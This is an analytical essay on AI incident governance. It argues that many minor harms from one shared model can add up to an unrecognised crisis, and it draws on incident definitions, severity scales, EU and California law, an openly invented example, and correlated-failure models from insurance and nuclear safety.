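# Recognising a Crisis Made of Many Small Failures of One AI Model

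## Small harms, one model: the problem and its terms

A company that builds a large, general-purpose AI model may supply it to thousands of other organisations, which run it inside their own software. A hospital might use it to summarise patient records, and a lender to read income statements. A fault in the model can therefore do damage in many places at once. Sometimes the damage in each place is slight, a mistake that somebody corrects and forgets, but the total is large. To recognise such a total as an emergency, someone has to score the harms, connect reports from unrelated organisations, notice that there are too many, trace them to the model, add up the harms and decide whether the total calls for emergency measures.

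Most writing on AI emergencies is about more dramatic events. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the policy institute Chatham House, imagine cascading AI failures freezing financial markets and autonomous weapons crossing red lines. The essay *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* stresses that an AI malfunction could spread across connected networks in minutes, while an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days. A crisis made of small failures may be neither dramatic nor fast, but like the dramatic cases, it involves many organisations that depend on the same few suppliers.

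### One developer, many deployers

The organisation that builds a model is its developer. An organisation that uses the model in its own service is a deployer. Often another company sells the deployer a product with the model already built in, such as patient-record software, so a hospital can depend on a model that nobody on its wards has heard of.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, distinguishes a model from an AI system. A model becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, as Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) explain in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. The distinction matters for tracing faults. The hospital's summariser and the lender's summariser are different systems, with different screens, instructions and staff reading the output, so they look unconnected from outside even though they share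 a model.

Deployers of the same model usually share its updates. Many never hold a copy of the model; their software sends text to servers run by the developer or a cloud company and receives text back. When the developer changes the model on those servers, every system that relies on it can start to behave differently on the same day, even though no deployer has changed anything. Some deployers stay on a fixed version and switch later, so the change still reaches them, but at different times.

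The EU AI Act lists availability to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union among the markers of a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities, so its drafters evidently thought one model could realistically reach that many businesses. Wilkinson and colleagues count dependence on a small number of model providers as a risk in its own right, and warn that a simultaneous failure at the major ones could bring down services including banking, health care and food distribution.

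The chain that spreads a fault also divides the knowledge needed to find it. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) reports a closed discussion among 36 experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. It notes that developers know how the model behaves but do not see what happens to patients or borrowers, while deployers see the consequences but lack the technical knowledge. Confidentiality clauses in their contracts typically stop each side from looking at the other's data. When harm occurs, no one can tell whether it began in the base model, in fine-tuning (later training for a special purpose), in the software that connects the model to other systems, or in the way staff used it, so each party can plausibly blame another. Investigators often cannot even establish which system was involved or where else it is running.

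### Incident, emergency, crisis

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. It first appeared in the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), and Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, give it in full. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of these kinds:

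- injury or harm to the health of a person or group
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

If the harm has not happened but plausibly could, the OECD's term is an AI hazard.

Three features of the OECD's wording matter for small, scattered harms. It sets no minimum size, so a single patient's minor injury is enough, although the legal definitions that trigger a duty to report are narrower. It includes indirect harm, such as when a clerk makes a wrong decision because a summary misled her. It also allows for a series of events, so an investigator need not treat a thousand failures with one cause as a thousand incidents. However, it doesn't explain what makes separate events a series.

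*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists that gap among its unsolved questions. These include whether a recurring failure counts once or many times, and how to count the harm one model causes across many people or many separate deployments. Experts convened by The Future Society disagreed on a related point. Some definitions cover only discrete incidents, while others also include diffuse effects on society that have no single identifiable cause. Harms that continue at a low level fit poorly under definitions limited to discrete incidents.

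For what lies above an incident, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, has its own vocabulary. Mai Lynn Miller Nguyen set it out in May 2025 in *What Is an Artificial Intelligence Crisis and What Does It Mean to Prepare for One?*, and Gomez and colleagues summarise it:

| Term | Meaning in Nguyen's scheme |
|---|---|
| Incident | limited in scope, contained without wide spillover, recoverable |
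| Emergency | a faster-moving, more urgent threat that needs immediate national or even international intervention |
| Crisis | the most severe stage: a disruption that causes large-scale harm, often across borders or sectors |

"Incident" is narrower here than in the OECD's usage, where an incident can be of any size. The bigger difficulty is that the terms describe stages of escalation. Nguyen defines preparedness as the capacity to stop hazards, incidents and emergencies from escalating into a crisis, and to limit the damage if they do. This definition fits a single event that grows better than it fits harm that stays small in each place and is large only because it occurs in so many places. Such a case could meet the description of a crisis, large-scale harm across sectors, without ever passing through the fast and urgent middle stage that would normally alert people.

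The OECD also has a top category, the AI disaster. EWSolutions' *AI incidents a rising tide of trouble* quotes the definition of this as a serious AI incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope. Its effects may be immediate and local, or widespread and long-lasting, so the category could cover slow, scattered harm. But a disaster must first be a *serious* incident, so minor harms can qualify only if someone has already decided to count them as one incident.

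### What a severity scale and a declaration do

Responders cannot send everyone to every incident, so a response plan includes a severity scale, a ranked set of levels running from, for instance, negligible to catastrophic. An assessor assigns each report a level, which determines who is told, how soon, and what resources they get. Staff only record an event at the lowest level, while ministers meet to deal with one at the highest. The Future Society recommends this kind of grading for AI, with compulsory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings.

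Some governments have begun to set up formal procedures for responding to AI incidents. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that China now classes AI security incidents with natural and national disasters, and that a national standards committee issued an emergency-response guide for generative AI services in September 2025. According to The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Chinese national guidelines set out severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

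A declaration, unlike a severity level, is a formal decision by a public authority that an emergency or crisis exists, and it starts measures the authority prepared in advance. A flood can do damage without any declaration, but declaring an emergency changes what officials may do about it and who is in charge. For AI, Wilkinson and colleagues have in mind tools such as protocols for shutting down a model and mechanisms for deploying patches. They want governments to have crisis powers with predefined trigger conditions and democratic accountability. The Future Society also calls for emergency powers with explicit activation thresholds, arguing that confusion about authority wastes time when time is shortest.

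A plan with both parts can fail in two places. The assessors may never give anything a high enough level for it to reach the people who can declare a crisis. Or the reports may reach those people but match none of their trigger conditions.

### An invented example

In this invented example, 1,200 organisations in health care, lending and public benefits use the same model to summarise documents. The summaries are generally good, but in a normal month each organisation sees one minor harm from a faulty summary, or 1,200 harms in total.

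Then the developer releases an update that improves the model in most respects but occasionally makes it drop a negation. "The patient should not restart the tablets" becomes "The patient should restart the tablets". A summary of a loan file includes missed payments when the file records none, and a benefits claimant who does not live with a partner is recorded as living with one. People catch many of these errors before they matter. The rest cause an average of two additional minor harms per organisation per month, such as a patient feeling ill for a day, a lender refusing an applicant and reversing the decision after a complaint, or a payment arriving two weeks late.

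| | Before the update | After the update | Extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harms per organisation per month | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Minor harms per month, all 1,200 organisations | 1,200 | 3,600 | 2,400 |

No organisation notices the tripling. If harms occur at random at a steady average of one a month, a hospital will have three or more in about 8% of months, or roughly once a year, even when nothing is wrong. Three minor complaints therefore seem like a slightly bad month. Even after the update raises the average to three, chance alone would leave about 240 of the 1,200 organisations with one harm or none in the first month, and so with no reason to investigate. If the fault went uncorrected for a year, it would cause 28,800 extra harms across all the organisations.

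In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that affected an estimated 8.5 million Windows devices, a figure from Microsoft that Gomez and colleagues cite. This real failure had much the same structure as the invented case, with one supplier, one update, and customers in every sector. It was easy to recognise because the computers crashed. Each victim knew at once that something was unusually wrong and could see on the news that others had the same trouble at the same hour. In the invented case, the new errors look like the old ones and surface over weeks in complaint files that nobody compares.

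Sudden failures also have a political advantage. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a damaging and highly visible crisis can break down resistance to change and make previously unwilling governments willing to coordinate. If the same amount of harm is spread thinly over 1,200 organisations, there is no single event to film and no moment when an official has to answer for it.

### Do they belong together, is it abnormal, is it an emergency?

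The example runs together three questions that need separate answers.

A sick patient and a refused loan have little in common except a missing "not". If the update caused both, they have a common cause, meaning one fault or shared component that produces failures in many places. An assessor could then treat them as a composite incident, which is several incidents with the same cause, assessed together as if they were one. Only 2,400 of the 3,600 monthly harms belong in it, because the other 1,200 would have happened without the update. A hospital's complaint log doesn't show which harms the update caused.

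To judge whether a total of 3,600 harms is abnormal, we need to know the baseline, which is the rate of harm to expect when nothing unusual is happening, and the exposure, which is how much people and organisations use the model. If the number of organisations had tripled from 1,200 to 3,600 while each still saw its usual one harm a month, the total would be the same 3,600 and there would be no fault to find. An abnormal count also doesn't prove a common cause, since a new and easier complaint form could increase the number of reports while the model stayed the same. Harms can also share a cause without being abnormal, as the 1,200 harms of a normal month may well do if they come from the model's everyday imperfection.

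Whether these harms amount to an emergency depends on how quickly they can be stopped and put right, as well as on how many there are. A regulator might be certain that one update is causing 2,400 extra harms a month and still be right not to use emergency powers, if the developer can withdraw the update that afternoon and the lenders and benefits offices can correct their mistakes. The answer could change if the developer disputes the finding, if deployers cannot switch back, or if some of the "minor" harms to patients turn out to be lasting. Officials would need to agree on a rule for that judgement before the event. Gomez and colleagues found that no operational criteria exist for moving from national handling to international coordination.

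## Why scoring incidents one at a time misses the total

Severity scales usually score each incident separately. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a detailed public scale of this sort to rate entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that editors build from news stories and other third-party reports. According to the initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, the tracker covers 1,600 incidents.

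### How the scale works

The tracker's kinds of harm come mostly from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* sets out a framework for describing harm but leaves severity and spread to future versions. An early CSET severity scale, which the AI Incident Database still displays, uses verbal labels such as "negligible", which means a minor inconvenience or expense that is easily remedied.

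The MIT project kept CSET's approach and added numbers. It began with ten categories. Five cover physical injury, lost money, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are privacy, civil and human rights, differential treatment (such as discrimination), harm to democratic norms, and content that is toxic or malicious. The project later added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's ability to know what is true), and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels. MIT FutureTech, a research group that used the ten-category version in a survey of experts, published the full criteria. Four of the categories look like this:

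| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | none to minor injuries | under $10,000 | none to noticeable bias | none, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | clear to systemic discrimination | identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | widespread to institutionalised discrimination | identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
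| 4 Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | more than 1 million people |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion and up | systemic oppression worldwide | total surveillance or global loss of privacy |

For money, each of the lower boundaries is a hundred times the one before. (A loss between $10 billion and $100 billion has no level at all, presumably by oversight.)

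A language model does the scoring. In the original tool, which Mylius built and describes in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), the model first summarises the reports on an incident and lists the harms in them. A second, separate request then has the model rate each harm using only that structured list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings. Each incident gets a level in every category, and level 1 also covers incidents with no reported harm of that type.

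### Why the highest score stays low

To turn scores into a decision, a plan needs a rule. Gomez and colleagues use the MIT scale in their framework for international escalation, and their severity test is whether harm in any single category has reached level 4. MIT FutureTech similarly told its experts to go by the highest level when several types of harm were possible. Both rules take a maximum. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the level of incident *i* in category *j*, the severity alarm sounds when the largest *s*(*i*, *j*) is 4 or more. (The framework of Gomez and colleagues has other routes to escalation, including confirmed harm in two or more jurisdictions, so failing the severity test doesn't end the matter.)

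In the invented example, an update to a summarising model causes 2,400 extra minor harms a month. A patient who feels ill for a day has a minor injury, which is level 1. A loan refusal that the lender reverses, or a payment two weeks late, might cost somebody a few hundred dollars, which is also level 1. Since all 2,400 harms are level 1, the highest score among them is 1, and it would still be 1 if there were 24 million.

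Adding up the levels would be no better, because three level 1 losses do not make a level 3 loss. Level 3 begins at $1 million, and it takes more than a hundred level 1 losses of just under $10,000 each to exceed that. An assessor would have to add up the harms and then rate the total. Suppose the 1,200 organisations are 400 hospitals, 400 lenders and 400 benefits offices, and each extra harm at a lender or benefits office costs someone $500. The first month's losses come to $800,000, which would be level 2 if it were a single loss.

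Adding the incidents together can raise the financial score but not the physical one, unless someone also rewrites the criteria. Until someone dies, the criteria for physical harm depend on how bad the injuries are, not on how many people are injured. The update makes 800 patients a month feel ill for a day, or 9,600 in a year, and all of that still counts as "minor injuries".

The MIT AI Risk Initiative acknowledges on its tracker page that the scale rates individual incidents and so misses diffuse harms that build up across many events, such as the displacement of workers.

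Taking the maximum also discards information within a single incident. Imagine a fault that kills 40 people, costs $60 million and exposes the medical records of 800,000 patients. Each of these harms is level 3, so the maximum is 3. A fault that costs a few banks $110 million and injures nobody is level 4. Few people would consider the second fault worse, but it is the only one that passes the severity test.

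Mylius cautions that a level in one category is not equivalent to the same level in another. That is a good reason not to add levels across categories, but it is also a problem for using the maximum. A rule triggered by level 4 in any category treats a $100 million loss and a privacy breach affecting more than a million people as equally alarming. Gomez and colleagues concede that putting such different harms on a shared scale involves a value judgement. Other fields have explicit ways to make that judgement, such as the World Health Organization's disability weights, and the tracker's data would allow something similar. An earlier MIT AI Risk Initiative page singles out incidents with moderate or high scores in several categories, and reports that their number almost doubled from 2023 to 2024.

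### The European Union's "serious incident"

Under most legal reporting duties, the developer or deployer either has to report an event or doesn't. Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act, quoted in full by Sidhu and colleagues, defines a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four outcomes. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning whoever puts it on the market, to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authorities. In the example, the provider would often be the company that sells the patient-record software, not the developer of the model inside it.

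The four outcomes treat the update's harms differently:

- **Death, or serious harm to a person's health.** The text refers to *a person's* health, so thousands of brief illnesses in different people do not qualify.
- **Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.** Nothing in the example comes close.
- **Infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights.** This has no minimum size. A benefits office that wrongly records a claimant as living with a partner might breach the data-protection rule that records be accurate, and on the bare wording one such breach would be enough.
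- **Serious harm to property or the environment.** The text doesn't require the property to belong to one person, so a lawyer could try to add up many people's losses.

The rights category could therefore catch the example, but only one claimant at a time, and Gomez and colleagues doubt that anyone could test for it under time pressure without measurable proxies. Another obstacle for the property category is that the definition concerns the malfunctioning of an AI *system*, and the 1,200 organisations run many systems, from different vendors, on one model. A vendor that added up every loss from its own product would still see only part of the total. Gomez and colleagues conclude that the binding text has no time window, no minimum number of related events and no mechanism for combining reports across developers. That seems right, with one possible exception.

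The exception is the "widespread infringement", which Article 3(61) of the Act defines by harm to the *collective* interests of individuals, so in principle many small harms could qualify together. In one version, the harm must reach people in at least two member states besides the one where the conduct took place or the responsible company is based. In the other, the same operator must be committing infringements with common features in at least three member states at once. Article 73(3) applies the Act's two-day reporting deadline to widespread infringements as well as to infrastructure disruption, though Gomez and colleagues and Sidhu and colleagues both describe it as applying to the latter. The law firm A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) also lists widespread infringements as reportable alongside serious incidents.

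A widespread infringement requires an act or omission contrary to EU law that protects individuals. Somebody would therefore have to show that releasing a slightly worse summariser was unlawful before the number of people affected mattered. It is also unclear whether Article 73(3) creates a separate duty to report or only sets a faster deadline, because Article 73(1), which sets out the basic duty, mentions only serious incidents.

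### What the model's developer must report

The developer could in principle compare many deployments, and Article 55 of the Act requires some developers, the providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. The Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), comes close to describing the example, because it covers harm that can spread "at scale across the value chain". But it covers only risks specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, which would seem to exclude an error like dropping a "not". As Gomez and colleagues point out, these obligations also apply to models and their providers. They include no test for deciding when a particular set of incidents has spread far enough.

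The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can sign to show they comply, goes a little further. Its Measures 9.1 to 9.3 cover identifying and reporting serious incidents, and signatories must report patterns from their monitoring that relate to one. So if a patient died because of a faulty summary, the developer might have to tell the AI Office about the other cases too. Without that death, it would not have to report the pattern under these measures. Even after a death, the developer can wait to report near misses until a four-weekly update or a final report, which can come up to 60 days after the incident is resolved.

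Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest online platforms to assess their risks every year, which could expose repeated AI failures. But a year is a long time between assessments, each platform assesses only itself, and the requirement doesn't cover hospitals or lenders.

It is also unclear when Article 73 will begin to matter. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reported a delay to the rules for high-risk systems. Article 73(1) binds only providers of those systems, so its reporting duty probably has little practical force until the rules apply, whatever its own start date. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents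 may not be. If the Act can fail to cover conspicuous single events, it is unlikely to cover scattered minor ones.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as partly a way for authorities to spot "potentially harmful patterns" early. But the reports they receive will be about incidents that were each serious on their own, so they would receive none about a pattern made entirely of minor incidents.

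### California's "single incident"

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets a far higher bar. It applies to developers of frontier models, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". Harm resulting from such a risk is one of four kinds of "critical safety incident". Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

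Papers cite these definitions inconsistently because SB 53 put two versions of them into two codes. The other version is in California's *Labor Code section 1107*.

| | Business and Professions Code | Labor Code |
|---|---|---|
| Used for | developers' reports to the state | protection of whistleblowers |
| Catastrophic risk | §22757.11(c) | §1107(a) |
| Critical safety incident | §22757.11(d) | §1107(c) |
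| Models covered | frontier models | foundation models, a broader class |
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights counts if it causes | death or bodily injury | death, bodily injury, or property damage or loss |

The duty to report is in §22757.13(c) of the Business and Professions Code. Gomez and colleagues attribute it to Labor Code §1107 and cite §1107(d) for the four kinds of incident, but §1107(d) only defines "foundation model". A developer working from the Labor Code would wrongly think it had to report a theft of model weights that caused only financial loss, when the duty covers such a theft only if it causes a death or an injury.

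Both versions contain the words "single incident", but neither defines "incident". If one faulty update seriously injured 60 patients in 60 hospitals, a prosecutor could argue that the update was the single incident, and the developer could argue that there were 60. This dispute doesn't affect the invented example, because a catastrophic risk also requires the model to do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A summariser that drops a negation does none of these, so the example would fall outside the definition even if "single" were deleted from the statute.

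Sidhu and colleagues report that New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the Act has the same limits. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, adds that California's emergency office lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, even after it receives a report.

### What scoring one at a time does well

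Per-incident scoring is still useful despite these gaps, because an assessor can score a report on the day it arrives, using only what is in it. To add harms together, she needs other organisations' reports and some reason to think the incidents share a cause. Gomez and colleagues think that, at first assessment, a single provider can reliably match only technical causes, such as a shared model. Finding broader patterns requires a central body that can see incidents from many providers.

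Per-incident scores are also easy to check, because two people can rate the same report and compare their scores. Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that about 20% of incidents had a rating that differed from a human's by one or two points, mostly in categories without numbers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now reports that its tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. A one-point error can be large, since one level of financial loss covers a hundredfold range, but researchers can measure it.

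If a plan adds up reports, anyone who can generate reports can push it towards an alarm, and so can ordinary growth in the number of users. The invented model causes 1,200 minor harms even in a normal month. A plan that scores only the worst incident is harder to inflate, because a thousand copies of the same complaint count no more than one. But a company can easily lower that score by dividing one large failure into many small incidents.

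Its defenders could also argue that a fault which causes enough minor harms will eventually cause a serious one, which will alert people to the problem. Suppose one in 10,000 of the update's extra harms is serious, such as a patient dying after she restarts a tablet her doctor had stopped. With 2,400 extra harms a month, the chance of at least one serious case is about 21% in the first month and about 94% within a year. This safeguard is slow, and it depends on somebody treating the serious case as a reason to look for related ones, even though the report describes only one patient in one hospital.

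### One incident or 28,800?

All of these rules depend on where one incident stops and the next begins. For the invented update, still at $500 per financial harm, an assessor could count a year of extra harms in at least four ways:

| One incident for each | Incidents in the year | Largest financial loss in one incident | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| person harmed | 28,800 | $500 | 1 |
| organisation | 1,200 | $12,000 | 2 |
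| sector | 3 | $4.8 million | 3 |
| faulty update | 1 | $9.6 million | 3 |

The same events can be level 1, 2 or 3, depending on how they are counted. None of the counts reaches level 4, so adding up small harms doesn't always reveal a catastrophe. But if the average loss were $5,300, still level 1 for each person, the total would be about $102 million. The update would then be level 4 if counted as one incident and no higher than level 3 if counted any other way.

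Editors of the AI Incident Database have for years had to choose whether to record related harms as one incident or many. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) calls this the problem of multiplicity. One of its hard cases is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, in part because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could record the scandal as a single umbrella event or record a separate incident for every family. Paeth and colleagues add that when a language model is popular, even a small probability of error can affect thousands of people.

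The database partly solves this with the "variant", an incident that has the same causative factors as a known one, produces similar harms and involves the same AI systems. Variants save editors from writing thousands of near-identical entries, and they would work well for 400 lenders that use the same product and make the same kind of mistake. They would not connect a refused loan to a sick patient, even though the cause is the same, because the harms are not similar. The systems are also different if "system" means what it does in the EU AI Act.

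Paeth and colleagues also describe harms so widely distributed that no individual case shows them. The database records these as broad incidents, though they are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare with others. Other collections define incidents more narrowly. The AIAAIC Repository's definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, requires a *sudden* event that becomes public, so a slow rise in private complaints would not qualify. Sidhu and colleagues still list how to count repeated failures as an open problem for AI. EU financial regulators have already settled a version of this problem for banks' IT failures by requiring firms to assess incidents with the same apparent root cause together.

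## How a shared model makes failures correlated

A rule that groups incidents by root cause is useful only if single causes often produce many failures. With human error, they usually don't. If 1,200 clerks in 1,200 offices summarise documents by hand, one clerk's bad day has no effect on the other offices, and over a month the good and bad days roughly cancel out. When one model does all the clerks' work and performs badly, it does so in every office at once.

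### Same weights, same update, same blind spots

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. Deployers of the same version use the same weights. If those weights make the model likely to drop a "not" from a certain kind of sentence, that error is likely wherever such sentences appear, whether in a hospital or a bank. A faulty update changes the weights for every deployer that receives it.

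Other faults are present from the start because the training data has gaps. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes a rare group of qualified people who happen to be missing from the data behind several firms' models. All the models may reject a member of this group because nothing in the data distinguishes her from people they should reject. Training another model on the same data helps little, so the firms need more data.

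Gomez and colleagues call this kind of spread common exposure, in which many organisations fail because they depend on the same thing. They contrast it with contagion, where one organisation's failure causes the next. Responders can stop a contagion by cutting the first organisation off from the network, but disconnecting one hospital's summariser does not help a lender whose copy of the model has the same fault.

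Deployments with identical weights don't all fail together. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a language model that mistakes threatened legal action for a lawsuit already filed. The mistake could enter several insurers' calculations at once, but its cost to each would depend on the insurer's own business, fine-tuning and actuarial models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that providers maintain several families of models with different failure modes, so two customers of the same provider may not share a fault.

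Language models' answers also vary randomly, but this may not do much to stop copies from making the same errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91 across questions, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When the researchers subtracted the model's average error on each question in that run, the correlation almost disappeared. The copies make similar errors because they answer the same question with the same weights, and the rest of the error is random.

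### What a small correlation does to the total

Suppose *N* deployments each have a probability *p* of failing in a given month, and any two have a correlation *r* between their failures. The expected number of failures is *Np*, whatever the value of *r*. The variance, which measures how widely the number swings around that average, is

*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

Each deployment contributes *p*(1 − *p*) on its own, which gives the part outside the square brackets. Correlation adds *rp*(1 − *p*) for each deployment paired with each of the *N* − 1 others. With 10,000 deployments there are almost 100 million of these pairings, so even a tiny *r* can make them add up to more than the deployments' own contributions.

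Take *N* = 10,000 and *p* = 0.001:

| | Independent (*r* = 0) | Slightly correlated (*r* = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per month | 10 | 10 |
| Variance | about 10 | about 1,009 |
| Standard deviation | about 3 | about 32 |

The number of failures can't fall below zero, so a standard deviation of 32 around an average of 10 must mean many quiet months and a few very bad ones. One pattern that fits is ten months with no failures followed by one with about 110. If the failures were independent, a month with even 30 would occur about once in four million months.

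Correlation matters to insurers because they rely on losses averaging out. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) reports that Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, thinks insurers may be able to absorb a large loss from one client but cannot easily price correlated losses from an AI provider's failure. More clients wouldn't solve the problem. With a million independent deployments, the standard deviation would be about 3% of the expected number of failures. With *r* = 0.01, the standard deviation would still be more than three times the expected number, as it was with 10,000 deployments.

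In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, reach a similar result for AI agents in finance. They show that a shared model sets a floor on worst-case losses that remains however many agents there are. A bad update is one of the shocks they consider. They conclude that only reducing dependence on any one model can remove this floor, and that monitoring cannot. However, their proof that detection fails concerns irreversible harm. Early detection could still help in the invented example, where withdrawing the faulty update after one month instead of twelve would prevent 26,400 of the 28,800 extra harms.

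The correlation of 0.01 is only an illustration, but it isn't extreme. If a faulty update like the invented one were in force in one month out of 20, at random, the correlation between two organisations' monthly counts of harm would be about 0.15. That correlation would come entirely from not knowing whether the update was in force that month. Once people knew, one hospital's count would give no further information about another's.

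### Common-cause failure in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. A reactor might have two cooling pumps, so that one can take over if the other fails. If each pump fails one time in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. But a batch of bad seals or a mistake in the maintenance manual could disable both. If just 5% of each pump's failures come from a shared cause like these, both pumps fail about one time in 20,000, which is 50 times as often as if the failures were independent.

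The beta-factor model expresses this by splitting each component's failure rate, λ, into two parts:

λ = λ<sub>ind</sub> + λ<sub>ccf</sub>

Here λ<sub>ind</sub> is the rate of independent failures and λ<sub>ccf</sub> is the rate of common-cause events, each of which disables the whole group. Beta is the common-cause share, λ<sub>ccf</sub>/λ, so it is 0.05 for the pumps. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), Fleming devised this model, and it is still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronic systems.

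With a beta of 0.01, about ten of the 10,000 AI deployments fail in almost every month, but all 10,000 fail together once in 100,000 months, or about 8,300 years. The mean is still 10 and the standard deviation about 32, the same as when ten months in every eleven have no failures and the other has 110. These two patterns require different preparation, so a planner needs to know more than the mean and the correlation.

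The all-or-nothing event fits AI worst. A faulty update makes each summariser get some sentences wrong rather than stopping it, and most of the mistakes do no harm. A binomial version of the model fits better, because a shock hits the whole group but each component fails only with a certain probability. The month with 110 failures would be a shock that gives each deployment a 1.1% chance of failing. Engineers also have the alpha-factor model, which uses a separate fraction for failures that involve exactly one component, exactly two, and so on. This is practical for four pumps, but 10,000 deployments would need 10,000 fractions.

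Borrowing these models raises two other problems. First, pumps are backups for each other, so engineers mainly fear losing all of them. A hospital's summariser is no backup for a lender's, so the main concern is how many people the failures harm. Second, estimating beta requires a long record of similar equipment. Even in engineering, as *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) observes, there is usually plenty of information about a component's total failure rate but very little about common-cause failures. AI developers may replace a model before anyone has such a record for it.

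One idea from nuclear safety does apply well here. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), on digital control systems in nuclear plants, separates the cause of a failure from the coupling factor that lets it reach several components. In the invented example, the cause is the model's tendency to drop a "not", and the coupling factor is the shared model. A hospital may also share a cloud company with one group of organisations and a patient-record software vendor with another. The nuclear method can handle such overlaps by giving each group its own beta.

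### Algorithmic monoculture

Computer scientists call the use of shared models algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan set out the theory in 2021, defining monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. According to Cohen and colleagues' summary of that work, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, noisier judgements would. This can happen even when the algorithm doesn't malfunction. If employers competing for the same applicants use the same algorithm, they all overlook the same good ones.

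Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that critics of monoculture overstate their case (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). They point out that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will go without, however many algorithms the employers use. They also think a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to detect and eliminate. The jobs argument doesn't apply to faulty summaries, because no fixed number of patients has to receive the wrong instructions. A shared model may still make faults easier to detect, and a repair can spread as widely as the fault did, but only after someone notices the fault.

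Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether models that share components all fail the same people. They divided the observed rate at which every model failed the same person by the rate expected if the failures were unrelated. A ratio above 1 means that the models all failed the same people more often than chance would explain.

In one set of experiments, researchers trained simple models for different tasks, such as predicting a person's income and whether the person had health insurance. Some groups of models learned from the same people's records, and others from separate samples of the same population. Across three datasets and four types of model, sharing records generally raised the ratio but hardly changed accuracy, so anyone who checked only each model's accuracy would have missed the effect.

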